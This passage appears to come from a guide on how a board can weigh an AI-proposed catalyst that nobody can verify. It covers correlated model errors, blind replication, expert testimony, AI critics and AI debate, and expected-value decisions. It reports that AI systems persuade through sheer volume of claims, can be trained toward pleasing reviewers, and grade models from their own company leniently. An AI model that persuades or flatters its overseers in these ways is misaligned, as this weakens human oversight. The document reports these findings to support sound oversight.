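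Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, suggest another way to choose models. They measured how much a compression program could shorten two models' text by using patterns found in both. Among 38 models, the pairs with the fewest shared patterns had about half as much correlated failure as the pairs with the most. Similarity in the meaning of their answers made almost no difference. The effect was modest, and nobody has tested it on decisions like this one.

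To check the proposed catalyst, the chemists give a second model a list of 20 materials and ask which would reach the target yield. They don't reveal which one the first system proposed, because that might sway the second model's answer. The second model picks the new catalyst. Suppose that among proposals that had already passed the plant-data test, it picks 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the incorrect ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the even odds become 3 to 2, and the chance that the catalyst works rises from 50% to 60%.

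A manager might treat this agreement as a second independent test, as good as the plant-data test. The manager would then multiply the odds by 4 again, get 4 to 1, and tell the board 80%. The 20-point difference comes entirely from errors the two models share.

If the second model had rejected the catalyst, the estimate would have changed more. The model rejects 10% of true proposals and 40% of false ones, so a rejection would have lowered the odds that the proposal was true from even to 1 to 4, or a 20% chance. Disagreement between models is therefore worth reporting to the board. Corporate Board Member's *Beware 'AI Think'* describes asking five leading AI platforms identical questions and getting different, sometimes opposite, answers. The article calls this groupthink, but it is closer to the reverse. The disagreement showed the people who asked that some of the answers had to be wrong.

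Running a second model to check an answer usually costs little. The larger burdens are disclosing a confidential recipe to another supplier and collecting enough earlier proposals to measure how often the second model agrees with false ones.

### Predictions made in advance

An answer usually implies more than the one result the company wants. If the new catalyst works as described, it should also produce certain by-products and lose activity at a certain rate. The chemists can ask the system to predict these effects in numbers and set a date for checking each one. For example, the system might predict that the catalyst will lose between 2% and 4% of its activity in its first 200 hours, and the laboratory would measure the loss by March 1st. Someone outside the project should keep the predictions and a written rule for what counts as a miss. Otherwise people can easily explain a miss away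 afterwards, especially since a language model will write a fluent explanation on request.

A good prediction would probably fail if the answer were false. If most catalysts lose between 2% and 4% of their activity in 200 hours, predicting that this one will do the same is a poor test of the answer. The chemists can check whether a prediction is a good test by asking what they would have predicted without the AI system.

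The precision of a test also matters. Suppose good demand forecasts predict next year's sales to within 2% in 60 cases out of 100, and poor ones do so in 15. A result within 2% then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the company accepts any result within 15%, good forecasts might pass 95 times out of 100 and poor ones 80 times, which lowers the ratio to about 1.2. The narrow range is a better test even though good forecasts miss it more often.

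The company must also count every prediction, because a record that leaves out the failures will look perfect. Althoubi wrote down 16 numerical predictions before running the analyses that tested them. Five failed, and three of those failures led Althoubi to rewrite or withdraw a claim.

A prediction may come true for another reason, and next year's sales are weak evidence of demand in twenty years. Similarly, the catalyst's early loss of activity cannot prove that it will last three years. Writing the predictions down takes a few hours. The main drawback is the wait, during which a competitor may act, so the company should predict consequences it can observe early.

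### Rebuilding the answer without seeing it

If an answer comes from data, the company can ask other people to work it out again. They receive the question and the raw data but not the AI system's answer, its method or its cleaned-up version of the data. If they knew the answer, they might keep looking for errors until their result matched it and then stop. For the same reason, nobody who has seen the answer should supervise them.

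In the catalyst case, the raw data might be thousands of measured reactions that the company gave to the system. Two statisticians and a chemist from another site could use them to rank the 20 materials on the chemists' list. A random ranking would put the new catalyst first or second 10% of the time. But the true likelihood ratio is lower than a comparison with chance suggests, because the AI system chose this material after it looked promising in the same data. If that was an accident, it could mislead the second team too. The company should find out how often this procedure gives a high rank to proposals that later failed.

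A match between the two teams' results makes it less likely that the answer depends on a coding slip, a misread column or an invented number, but it can't detect faults in the data. If a sensor in the old laboratory read ten degrees too high, both teams will reach the same wrong conclusion, and only new measurements can reveal the error.

A mismatch does not prove the answer false, because competent analysts can exclude different measurements and fit different formulas. The two teams should then compare their work step by step. The board should know if the catalyst ranks first only when the teams exclude one batch of measurements.

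People are likely to be better at this than another AI system. On the same three sets of questions, Kohli calculated between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes for human annotators, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The annotators were judging sentences, so these figures are only a rough guide to how statisticians would perform. If the second team gives the work to the original AI system, the company is only paying more to ask the same system again.

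Rebuilding takes weeks of skilled work and is usually the most expensive of these tests. It is also impossible if the system produced the recipe from patterns in text and there are no data to give the team.

### Changing the inputs

The company can also change the question and check whether the answer changes as it should. The chemists might first make changes that should not matter, such as converting temperatures from Celsius to kelvin, listing the ingredients in another order, or adding a paragraph about the plant's canteen. The predicted yield should stay almost the same.

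A language model's accuracy can depend on how a question is presented. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which changes of format alone moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) audited models on four-option, graduate-level science questions and found that some of their apparent confidence depended on where an option stood in the list. Althoubi reports that the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29% when the options were reordered.

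Stability alone is weak evidence, for the same reason that consistency is. A system that predicted a yield of 85% for every material would pass every stability test. Ding's audit took 50 samples per question. When at least 80% of the samples from gpt-4.1, a 2025 model, agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

So the chemists should also make changes that they already know would have a large effect. They could remove the active metal from the recipe, add sulphur to the raw material, or lower the temperature to a point where the reaction should almost stop. If the system still predicts 85%, its prediction doesn't depend on the chemistry.

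Zhang and colleagues included a test of this kind, in which they reversed the meaning of finance questions so that a different answer became correct. Of the consistent but wrong answers in this test, 85.7% were identical in every version, and the researchers suggest that the models may not have detected the reversal.

If the predictions change in the right direction, the answer depends on the facts it should, though perhaps in the wrong way. A system could correctly predict that sulphur harms catalysts, which is textbook knowledge, and still be completely wrong about this material. These tests take a few hours of a chemist's time and not much computing, so there is little reason to skip them.

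### Signs that a test is empty

A test that every proposal passes has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the plant-data test passed 80% of both true and false proposals, a pass would likewise leave the odds at 1 to 4. Directors can ask what result would have counted as a failure and which earlier proposals failed. If nobody can name a failed proposal, the company does not know whether the test can reject anything.

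A test can also lose its value through repetition. Suppose the catalyst fails on the plant data, and managers have the system revise the proposal until it passes. If each false version has an independent 20% chance of passing, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten will pass. The board should ask how many versions came before the one it is looking at.

The system may already have had access to the test data. An engineer might have pasted the plant records into it, or a supplier might have trained a newer version on them. If so, the system can reproduce the yields without being able to predict anything, and false proposals will pass the test nearly as often as true ones. Before the test, someone should check who has had access to the records and whether the system can search the company's files.

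Finally, the system that produced the answer may also have graded it. Liu and colleagues call this AI evaluating AI with no external ground truth, and cite research in which models' reasoning often got worse when they tried to correct it without outside help. Using a different model as the grader only partly solves this. Kim and colleagues had some models grade others and found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. A grader that would have made the same mistake marks the wrong answer as correct. When a supplier says an answer has passed an automated review, the board should ask which model reviewed it and how many known false answers that model has rejected.

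## Using experts and AI critics who cannot verify the answer either

After the tests, the company estimates a 60% chance that the catalyst works. Management then hires a consultant, a retired professor of catalysis, who reads the proposal and recommends it. Like the company's chemists, she cannot confirm that the catalyst will work. The board has to decide how much weight to give her recommendation, and whether she and the chemists could do something more useful than give an opinion.

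### Choosing between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree about something the novice cannot judge. Hardwig had described such trust as blind. Goldman thought a novice could often do better, and listed five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
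- appraisals by people who assess experts, including degrees and other credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

A novice usually cannot tell whether an expert's argument is sound. But if one expert answers every point her rival makes, and the rival never answers hers, the novice has some reason to think the first expert knows more. Goldman calls this *dialectical superiority*. He warns that speed and smoothness are poor signs of it, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both.

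A language model can write a smooth reply to any objection in seconds, so this kind of evidence is worth very little when the expert is an AI system. It is worth more with the consultant, provided she answers the chemists' objections without the system's help and cites facts they can look up. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that it is worth much even with people, because he expects well-prepared debaters to outshine real experts every time unless the experts are also skilled debaters.

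Credentials show that somebody has mastered what the examiners consider basic. The consultant's doctorate shows that she knows catalysis, but not that she can tell good AI proposals from bad ones. Similarly, an AI system's scores on chemistry tests show that it gives the answers chemists already accept, which is useful to know but is little evidence of whether it is right about a material nobody has made.

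Interests are often easier for a layperson to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may also have chosen to fund research on their better drugs, so bias need not explain the whole gap. The board should ask who recommended the consultant, who pays her and whether she will earn more if the conversion goes ahead. The AI system's developer wants to sell its product, and training on human approval may have made the system tend to please its reviewers.

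Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A novice can often check them even in a subject she does not understand, because a question that is hard today can be easy later. Few people could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22nd 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will know. In the same way, directors who know no chemistry can read that ten of the AI system's 50 earlier catalysts worked. They should also ask the consultant how many AI-generated materials she has endorsed and how many of those worked. If this is her first, she has no relevant track record, even if her career is distinguished.

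Levy accepts that these five criteria are sensible but argues that people can use them only to extend their existing trust to new sources. Someone who starts by trusting the wrong people will apply the criteria and end up trusting more of the wrong people. A board is better placed than most novices, because its members may have watched the head of research make predictions for years. Levy's argument is a good reason for the board to let the head of research choose the consultant and to be wary of a consultant introduced by the AI supplier.

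### When more voices add nothing

A manager might try to strengthen the case by finding two more consultants who agree. Goldman compares this to counting a guru's followers. If they believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone.

He makes the point with likelihood ratios. Let H be the claim that the catalyst works, X the first adviser's belief in it and Y the second adviser's. The likelihood ratio of their agreement is

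[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The first bracket is the value of the first adviser's support on its own, and the second is what the second adviser adds. If she always follows the first adviser, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1 and she adds nothing. She also adds nothing if she follows him only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as she is equally likely to follow him whether he is right or wrong.

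Suppose the AI system is the first adviser and the consultant is the second. If she endorses 80% of its proposals whether or not they work, her endorsement leaves the company's estimate at 60%. If she endorsed 80% of the proposals that work and 40% of those that don't, the ratio of the two rates would be 2, and the estimate would rise to 75%. The company has no records to calculate either rate, so it should stay at 60% for now.

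According to Goldman, a second adviser can add something in two ways. She can reach her conclusion by a separate route, such as her own experiment, or she can start from the first adviser's reasons and consider objections he never thought of. If advisers disagree, a few who have done either of these may deserve more weight than many who have done neither.

John Pollock objected to Goldman's principle, suggesting that a novice who knows of no connection between two experts may assume there is none, and can therefore count how many experts hold each view. Goldman answers that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person. Two consultants might, for example, have read the same AI-written summary. *When experts disagree* (2006) claims that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption.

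In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett discusses an objection by Jennifer Lackey. Suppose a student called Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. Lackey argues that his agreement may still count as evidence for the answer, and that copying adds nothing only when it is thoughtless. If Chad checked the answer first, two people have examined it. Even if he only satisfied himself that Beth was good at logic, he has provided some evidence that she is.

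Barnett thinks dependence can matter even when everyone has thought carefully. He imagines one person who tells a chicken's sex from its head movements, and millions who tell it from its walk. Both methods are 90% reliable, and everyone applies them perfectly. If the one person says female and the millions say male, an onlooker should consider the two about equally likely, because the millions all used the same method. Barnett concludes that if an observer could have predicted with certainty that several people would agree, their shared opinion counts only once.

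A board can use Barnett's test before it pays for another opinion. If everyone in the room already knows what the next consultant will say, they will learn nothing from her agreement, though they would learn a great deal if she refused to agree.

Levy adds that outsiders find it hard to judge whether experts are independent enough. Scientists have to rely on each other's work, and it takes knowledge of the field to tell when they rely on it too much. A company can avoid some of this difficulty by controlling how independently its reviewers work. It can decide which reviewers see the AI's explanation, which see only the recipe, and whether they may talk to each other before they report.

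### What experts can do without confirming the answer

Goldman distinguishes the main questions in a field from secondary ones about what evidence exists and how other specialists assess it. Nobody at the chemicals company can answer the main question of whether the catalyst works. The chemists and engineers can still answer many secondary questions, and the board should give them specific tasks.

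Reviewers who cannot verify the answer can still look for conflicts between it and known facts. The company's chemists have found none, but people in other jobs know facts that the chemists may not. A plant engineer might notice that one ingredient melts below the reactor's operating temperature. A buyer might know that the recipe would need more of a rare metal than the world produces in a year. The board should ask each reviewer which facts they compared with the proposal, because someone who reports "I found no problem" may have spent a week checking or only glanced at it.

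Experts can also list what would have to be true for the answer to be right. For the catalyst to last three years, for example, its particles of active metal must not clump in the heat, its pores must stay open, and the raw material must not contain too much sulphur. Each condition is easier to investigate than the whole proposal, and the catalyst cannot be more likely to work than the least likely of these conditions. If the chemists see only a 30% chance that the metal particles will stay apart, their view conflicts with the company's 60%, and somebody needs to find out which figure is wrong before the board votes.

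Finally, experts can estimate the damage if the answer is false. An engineer who does not know whether the catalyst works can still describe how it might fail. It might lose activity gradually, which operators would notice within weeks. It might also shed dust that blocks downstream equipment, or produce a toxic by-product. The engineer can say how soon anyone would notice each failure, whether the plant could return to the old catalyst, and whether the finance department's 40-million-dollar loss includes the cost of switching back.

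### How AI explanations affect reviewers

Reviewers may do these tasks badly if they first read the AI system's argument for its answer. To measure this effect, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, asked 162 members of the public to judge 15 AI-generated answers each about three articles on threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong, and a language model had written the wrong ones to be plausible. For example, one article reported that feeding predators had cut the share of nests they raided from 53% to 22%, but the false answer claimed a 35% rise in breeding success.

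The researchers divided the participants into three equal groups. One could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an AI-written explanation of the answer.

| What reviewers saw | Seconds per correct judgement | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | about 91% | about 26% |
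| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | about 84% | about 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | about 98% | about 60% |

The last two columns are calculated from the groups' average acceptance and accuracy, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. They imply that reviewers who had read the article were about 3.5 times as likely to approve a correct answer as a wrong one. This likelihood ratio was only about 1.6 for reviewers who had read the AI explanation instead.

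Overall accuracy reflected little of this difference, because people who accept nearly every answer do well on the correct ones. It was 85.7% with the article and 80.8% with the explanation, a gap that was not statistically significant. Participants were equally confident in all three groups. The harm was greatest for answers that summarised or combined several facts, as the catalyst proposal does.

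Professional chemists might be more careful than these volunteers. More neutral explanations might also have misled fewer people, since the researchers had told the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. But the participants who had the article could look up the correct answer. No document contains the answer about the catalyst, so its reviewers have less to check a persuasive explanation against.

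Requiring a person to approve every AI output does not solve the problem. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built for reviewing scientific literature, which stops at set points until a researcher approves its work. After a short trial, 22 of 63 users said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking. They might be more careful in practice, but their approval could be weak evidence that the output is correct.

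Reviewers may also take agreement between tools as confirmation. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026) watched 22 people check the statistics in an article with a table, a chart builder and two AI tools. Participants trusted the AI more when several tools agreed and less when its outputs were inconsistent. Relying on agreement is sensible if one of the tools is a table of the original data, but two AI tools may share the same mistake.

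### AI systems as persuaders

An AI system can also argue with its reviewers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI system, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again.

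The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a conversation about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters. When 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, it was still 4.1 points more persuasive than they were. In the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded people to give 21.3 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than a control group gave, while professional fundraisers managed 6.6 pence.

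The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones, since whether they felt lied to had almost no connection with the share of a persuader's claims that were false.

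The participants were volunteers discussing public policy, and the systems had instructions to persuade them, so a board reading a technical proposal is in a different position. But expertise may offer limited protection, because the AI's lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the topic (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less). A company can at least limit how much material reviewers get from the AI, since they have time to check every claim in a two-page explanation with ten claims, but not in a long chat with the system.

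Having AI in a meeting can also help. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026), small groups of sports fans made forecasts with and without AI agents that joined the discussion. When choosing between two teams, the groups with agents beat the accuracy implied by betting odds. They also did better than the groups without agents, though that difference was of borderline statistical significance. On over/under questions, which the fans knew much less about, both kinds of group did worse than the odds implied. Most participants thought the agents were helpful. These results suggest that AI may be more useful to people who know enough to challenge it, so it may be less help to a board judging an answer that nobody understands.

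### AI critics

The company can use an *AI critic*, a system set up to find faults in another system's answer or argue against it, instead of asking an AI system to defend the answer. A fault is often easier to check than a whole proposal. If the critic reports that a cited paper measured the yield at a lower temperature, a chemist can check the paper without having to trust the critic.

GPT-6 Astra acted as a critic when it found a mismatch between OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof and the code. In 2024, OpenAI researchers reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that a model trained to criticise code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported bugs that did not exist. People who worked with the model reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did alone.

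An AI critic told to find faults will probably find some in any proposal, so the number it lists doesn't show whether the proposal is good. The company can run a known-answer test on the critic, using earlier proposals that worked and others that failed. If its complaints about both groups are equally serious, the board should ignore its overall verdict and consider only the objections that somebody has checked.

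Silence from the critic is weak evidence for the answer, because the critic may share the blind spots of the system that wrote it.

### AI debate

In *AI debate*, two systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that maintaining a lie would be harder than exposing one. Each side attacks the weakest part of the other's case, and the dispute narrows until it depends on a point the judge can check.

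For example, one system might argue that the catalyst will last three years, and the other that it will fail within months because the metal particles will clump together. The first cites an experiment in which similar particles stayed apart. The second replies that the experiment was run at a lower temperature than the plant's. The judge can check that reply by looking up the two temperatures, even though she cannot predict how the particles will behave.

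In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. The debaters could quote from the text, and a program marked the genuine quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. The judges were more accurate when each debater drafted several arguments and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. Later that year, a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton tried a wider range of tasks with AI judges. Debate again helped when the debaters had a text the judge lacked. On other tasks, including mathematics and logic, it gave mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone.

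Results from 2025 were also mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AI systems than after consulting one. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, a group of models discussed a question among themselves instead of arguing before a judge. Their accuracy sometimes fell because models that had been right switched to other models' wrong answers. Irons and colleagues cite research on a simpler kind of explanation, an AI-written case for and against a claim, which reduced people's over-reliance on AI but did not remove it.

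A judge who cannot check the debaters' claims may reward the better speaker. Debate works only if the truth gives one side an advantage, but in the conversations Hackenburg and colleagues studied, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Debate at least gives both sides the same speed and fluency, so neither wins just by saying more. In Khan's experiment, the judge could also see which quotations were genuine, which gave the truthful side an advantage.

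The catalyst is a harder case than Khan's stories because neither debater has access to the answer. A debate could expose a misquoted paper or a forgotten condition, but two copies of one model would have the same gaps in knowledge and miss the same problems. The company should therefore use a debate to produce a list of points for people to check, and give little weight to which side won.

### A procedure for the meeting

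The board can show reviewers the AI's case late in the review and give them something to compare it with. The company's own chemists have already read the AI's explanation, so the board should include at least two reviewers who haven't read it.

1. Someone outside the project writes the exact claim on one page, with the composition, yield, lifetime and operating conditions. Each reviewer receives that page, the system's record and the test results. Without seeing the AI's reasoning or talking to the others, each one writes down the chance that the catalyst works and the main reason for the estimate.
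2. The reviewers read the source material, including the cited papers and the measurements, and write a second estimate.
3. They read the AI's explanation, in no more than two pages, and write a third.
4. A named opponent presents the case against the proposal. The chair appoints this person at the start, with the same time and access to records as the proposal's supporters. The opponent may use an AI critic but presents only objections that a person has checked.
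5. The reviewers discuss the proposal, beginning with those whose estimates changed most. They then write a final estimate, and the company secretary records who changed their mind and why.

The early estimates matter because people find it hard to remember what they thought before somebody persuaded them. Researchers also record people's judgments first. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment that 1,364 people completed. Participants answered questions and stated their confidence before any of them saw a language model's answers. In the main sample, they were right 62% to 65% of the time and on average 66% to 68% confident, so they were slightly overconfident even without AI.

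The opponent should preferably be someone who really doubts the proposal, since someone playing a part may give up too easily. The chair should also make clear that the opponent will not suffer if the catalyst turns out to work.

For the catalyst, the record might look like this.

| Reviewer | First estimate | After the sources | After the AI's explanation | Final | Main reason for changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
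| Outside chemist | 50% | 50% | 75% | 55% | Found the explanation convincing, but could name no new fact in it |
| Plant engineer | 60% | 45% | 45% | 60% | A cited lifetime came from a cooler reactor, but another paper reported the same lifetime at the plant's temperature |
| Head of safety | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% | No change |

The engineer changed his mind twice because of facts that other people could check. The chemist's 25-point rise came from the explanation alone, and most of it disappeared when her colleagues asked what she had learned. The discussion produced no new evidence about whether the catalyst works, so the company keeps its estimate of 60%.

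If there is time, the reviewers could make their final estimates again later. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers did not measure the effect after a week, so a short delay may not be enough.

The records become more useful once the company has made several decisions and learned which answers were right. It can then compare how far reviewers moved towards the AI's answer when it was right and when it was wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) uses this comparison to study how people judge AI answers. If reviewers moved just as far towards the wrong answers, the explanations were persuading them without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, and the company should stop circulating the explanations before a vote.

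## Deciding how much to stake

The reviewers' final estimate is a 60% chance that the catalyst works. The board can act without knowing for certain whether it will work. It can convert the plant, reject the proposal or find out more. The right choice depends on the possible gains and losses as well as the odds, so a 60% chance may be enough for some decisions but not for others.

### The break-even probability

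One way to compare the choices is by *expected value*: multiply each possible result by its probability, then add the products. If p is the chance that the catalyst works, G the gain if it does and L the loss if it does not, the expected value of converting the plant is

pG − (1 − p)L

Rejecting the proposal has an expected value of zero. The *break-even probability* is the value of p at which the two choices are equal. Setting the expression to zero and solving for p gives

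p = L / (L + G)

For the catalyst, this is 40 / (40 + 80), or one third. Above that probability, converting is better on average than rejecting, so a board could reasonably act on an answer that is probably false. If the catalyst has a 40% chance of working, for example, converting has an expected value of 8 million dollars.

If the chance of success is 20%, the rate for the system's earlier proposals, converting has an expected value of 0.2 × 80 − 0.8 × 40 = −16 million dollars. If the chance is 60%, the estimate after the outside tests, the expected value is 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 40 = +32 million dollars.

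The gain and the loss are also forecasts. If the AI system has overestimated the yield and the true gain is 50 million, the break-even probability rises to 44%. The finance department should finalize both figures before it hears the reviewers' estimate. Otherwise, a manager who wants the project can raise the forecast gain until the break-even probability falls below that estimate.

### The value of a pilot

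A *pilot* is a small trial run before the full commitment. For 2 million dollars, the company could test the catalyst in a small reactor fed with the plant's own raw materials. Suppose the pilot succeeds for 90% of true proposals and 10% of false ones, and the board converts the plant only if it succeeds. The table shows the chance of each outcome multiplied by its result, in millions of dollars.

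| Outcome | Result | If the chance is 20% | If the chance is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works, and the pilot succeeds | +80 | 18% × 80 = +14.4 | 54% × 80 = +43.2 |
| Works, but the pilot fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does not work, but the pilot succeeds | −40 | 8% × 40 = −3.2 | 4% × 40 = −1.6 |
| Does not work, and the pilot fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of the pilot | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Expected value | | +9.2 | +39.6 |

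If the board puts the chance that the catalyst works at 20%, it should reject an immediate conversion but would do well to pay for a pilot. A successful pilot would raise that chance to 69%, well above one third. If the board starts at 60%, a success would raise the chance to 93% and a failure would lower it to 14%.

At 60%, piloting first is worth 7.6 million dollars more than converting at once. The pilot saves an expected 14.4 million by stopping most bad conversions, but it costs 2 million to run and loses an expected 4.8 million because it sometimes fails a good catalyst.

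A pilot is useful only if its result could change the decision. With these figures, piloting first is the best choice when the catalyst's chance of working is between about 8% and 77%. Below 8%, success is too unlikely to justify the pilot's cost. Above 77%, the pilot's cost and the risk of discarding a good catalyst outweigh the losses the pilot would prevent.

The pilot also has to test for the catalyst's most likely failure. If the main danger is a slow loss of activity, far more than 10% of false proposals may pass a month-long trial. If 30% passed, piloting first would be worth 36.4 million instead of 39.6 million, which is still better than converting at once.

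### If failure could cost 400 million

Suppose an engineer finds that the catalyst might shed dust, wreck the equipment downstream and close the plant for a year. Failure could then cost 400 million dollars. The break-even probability rises to 400 / (400 + 80), or 83%.

At a 60% chance, converting at once is now worth 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 400 = −112 million. Piloting first is worth 43.2 − 0.04 × 400 − 2 = +25.2 million, because a successful pilot raises the chance to 93%, which is above the new threshold. If the chance had been only 20%, a successful pilot would have raised it to 69%, which is below the threshold. The board would then have no reason to pay for the pilot, because it should not convert even after a success.

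The pilot's error rate matters much more at these stakes. If 30% of false proposals pass instead of 10%, a successful pilot raises the chance from 60% to only 82%, just below the threshold, and the whole plan loses 6.8 million on average. Few companies have run enough pilots to tell a rate of 10% from one of 30%. If a company has piloted ten false proposals and one passed, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to 40%. Before the board relies on the +25.2 million, it should ask how many false proposals the engineers have piloted.

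### If the 60% is itself doubtful

Doubt about a probability does not by itself change the expected value of converting. Suppose the true chance is equally likely to be 40% or 80%. Converting is worth $8 million at 40% and $56 million at 80%, for an average of $32 million, the same as if the chance were known to be 60%. Doubt matters if the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, or if the company can reduce the doubt before it commits.

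The plant-data test's pass rates are uncertain, so the 60% becomes a range of about 35% to 77%. The next table shows the value of each choice across that range, in millions of dollars.

| Chance that the catalyst works | Convert at once (failure costs 40) | Pilot first (failure costs 40) | Convert at once (failure costs 400) | Pilot first (failure costs 400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | +2.0 | +20.6 | −232.0 | −2.8 |
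| 60% | +32.0 | +39.6 | −112.0 | +25.2 |
| 77% | +52.4 | +52.5 | −30.4 | +44.2 |

If failure costs 40 million, piloting first is the best choice across the whole range, though only narrowly at the top. Directors who disagree about whether the chance is 40% or 70% can therefore all vote for the pilot. If failure costs 400 million, converting at once is wrong across the whole range, and even the pilot loses a little at the bottom. The board might then ask for another cheap test first, or for a longer pilot, which fewer false proposals would pass.

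The range leaves out some sources of doubt. If the board had started from the 10% success rate for unfamiliar compositions instead of the overall 20%, the same tests would have raised the estimate to only 40%. The pilot would still be the best choice if failure cost 40 million.

### What the formula leaves out

Expected value treats every loss as money the company can earn back, but some harm is irreversible, such as metal leaking from the plant into groundwater. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a decision cannot be undone and better information is expected, keeping the choice open has a value that a simple comparison of expected gains and losses leaves out. The board can wait for the pilot and still convert later, but it may be unable to go back once it has dismantled the old reactor.

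A company can sometimes pay to make a decision easier to reverse. Suppose that for 5 million dollars it can keep the old reactor ready for use, which cuts the loss from a failed conversion from 40 million to 15 million. With a 60% chance of success, converting at once is then worth 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 15 − 5 = 37 million, or 5 million more than before.

The 40 million covers only what the company would lose. If a failure would also do 100 million dollars of damage to the plant's neighbours, the break-even probability for everyone together is 140 / (140 + 80), or 64%. At 60%, directors who consider only the company may approve converting at once, because it would gain the company 32 million on average, even though the company and its neighbours together would lose an average of 8 million.

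A choice that looks good on average can also carry a risk of ruin. If failure costs 400 million, piloting first at 60% leaves a 4% chance that the company converts to a catalyst that does not work. A company that took ten independent gambles like this would have a 34% chance of at least one failure. If one failure would bankrupt the company, good results on the other nine could not make up for it.

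In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed judging a gamble by the average logarithm of the resulting wealth, which gives more weight to losses that take most of what someone owns. By that measure, a company worth 500 million dollars should value the plan at about 6 million instead of 25.2 million, and a company worth 410 million should turn it down. Shareholders who own small stakes in many companies may reasonably object that they can absorb one bankruptcy and would prefer the higher average. Employees have more reason for caution because they usually have only one employer.

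Delay can also lose money, because a rival may act first. If failure costs 40 million and the chance of success is 60%, piloting is better than converting at once only if the delay reduces the original 80 million gain by less than about 14 million, leaving at least 66 million.

Finally, if the company rejects the answer but the catalyst works and a rival adopts it, the company may lose existing sales. Suppose this loss would be 30 million. If the answer is true, converting would then leave the company 110 million better off than rejecting, and the break-even probability would fall to 40 / (40 + 110), or 27%. A finance department that enters zero for rejection will underestimate its cost.

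### A stricter rule for losses without a limit

The break-even probability approaches 100% as the possible loss grows. It is 98% if failure could cost 4 billion dollars. To show with 95% confidence that a source is wrong less than 2% of the time, a company would need about 150 comparable answers with no failures. The chemicals company has 50, and 40 of them failed.

Sometimes nobody can estimate the loss, as with a persistent poison released near a city. Whoever guesses the figure can then make the formula give the answer they want. This is the best argument for a stricter rule, under which the board refuses to act on an unverifiable answer, however good the odds look, if nobody can say how much harm a mistake could do.

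Versions of this idea are known as the *precautionary principle*. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in 1979 that when the stakes are high enough, people should give more weight to predictions of disaster than to predictions of success. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments adopted a milder version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm when serious or irreversible damage threatens. In 2014 Nassim Taleb and co-authors proposed applying the strict version only to harm that could spread without limit, and handling local dangers by ordinary risk management.

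In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that strong versions of the principle forbid everything, because every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some risk. The chemicals company's present catalyst might also produce a poison that nobody has detected, so a rule based only on the worst imaginable case would forbid both catalysts.

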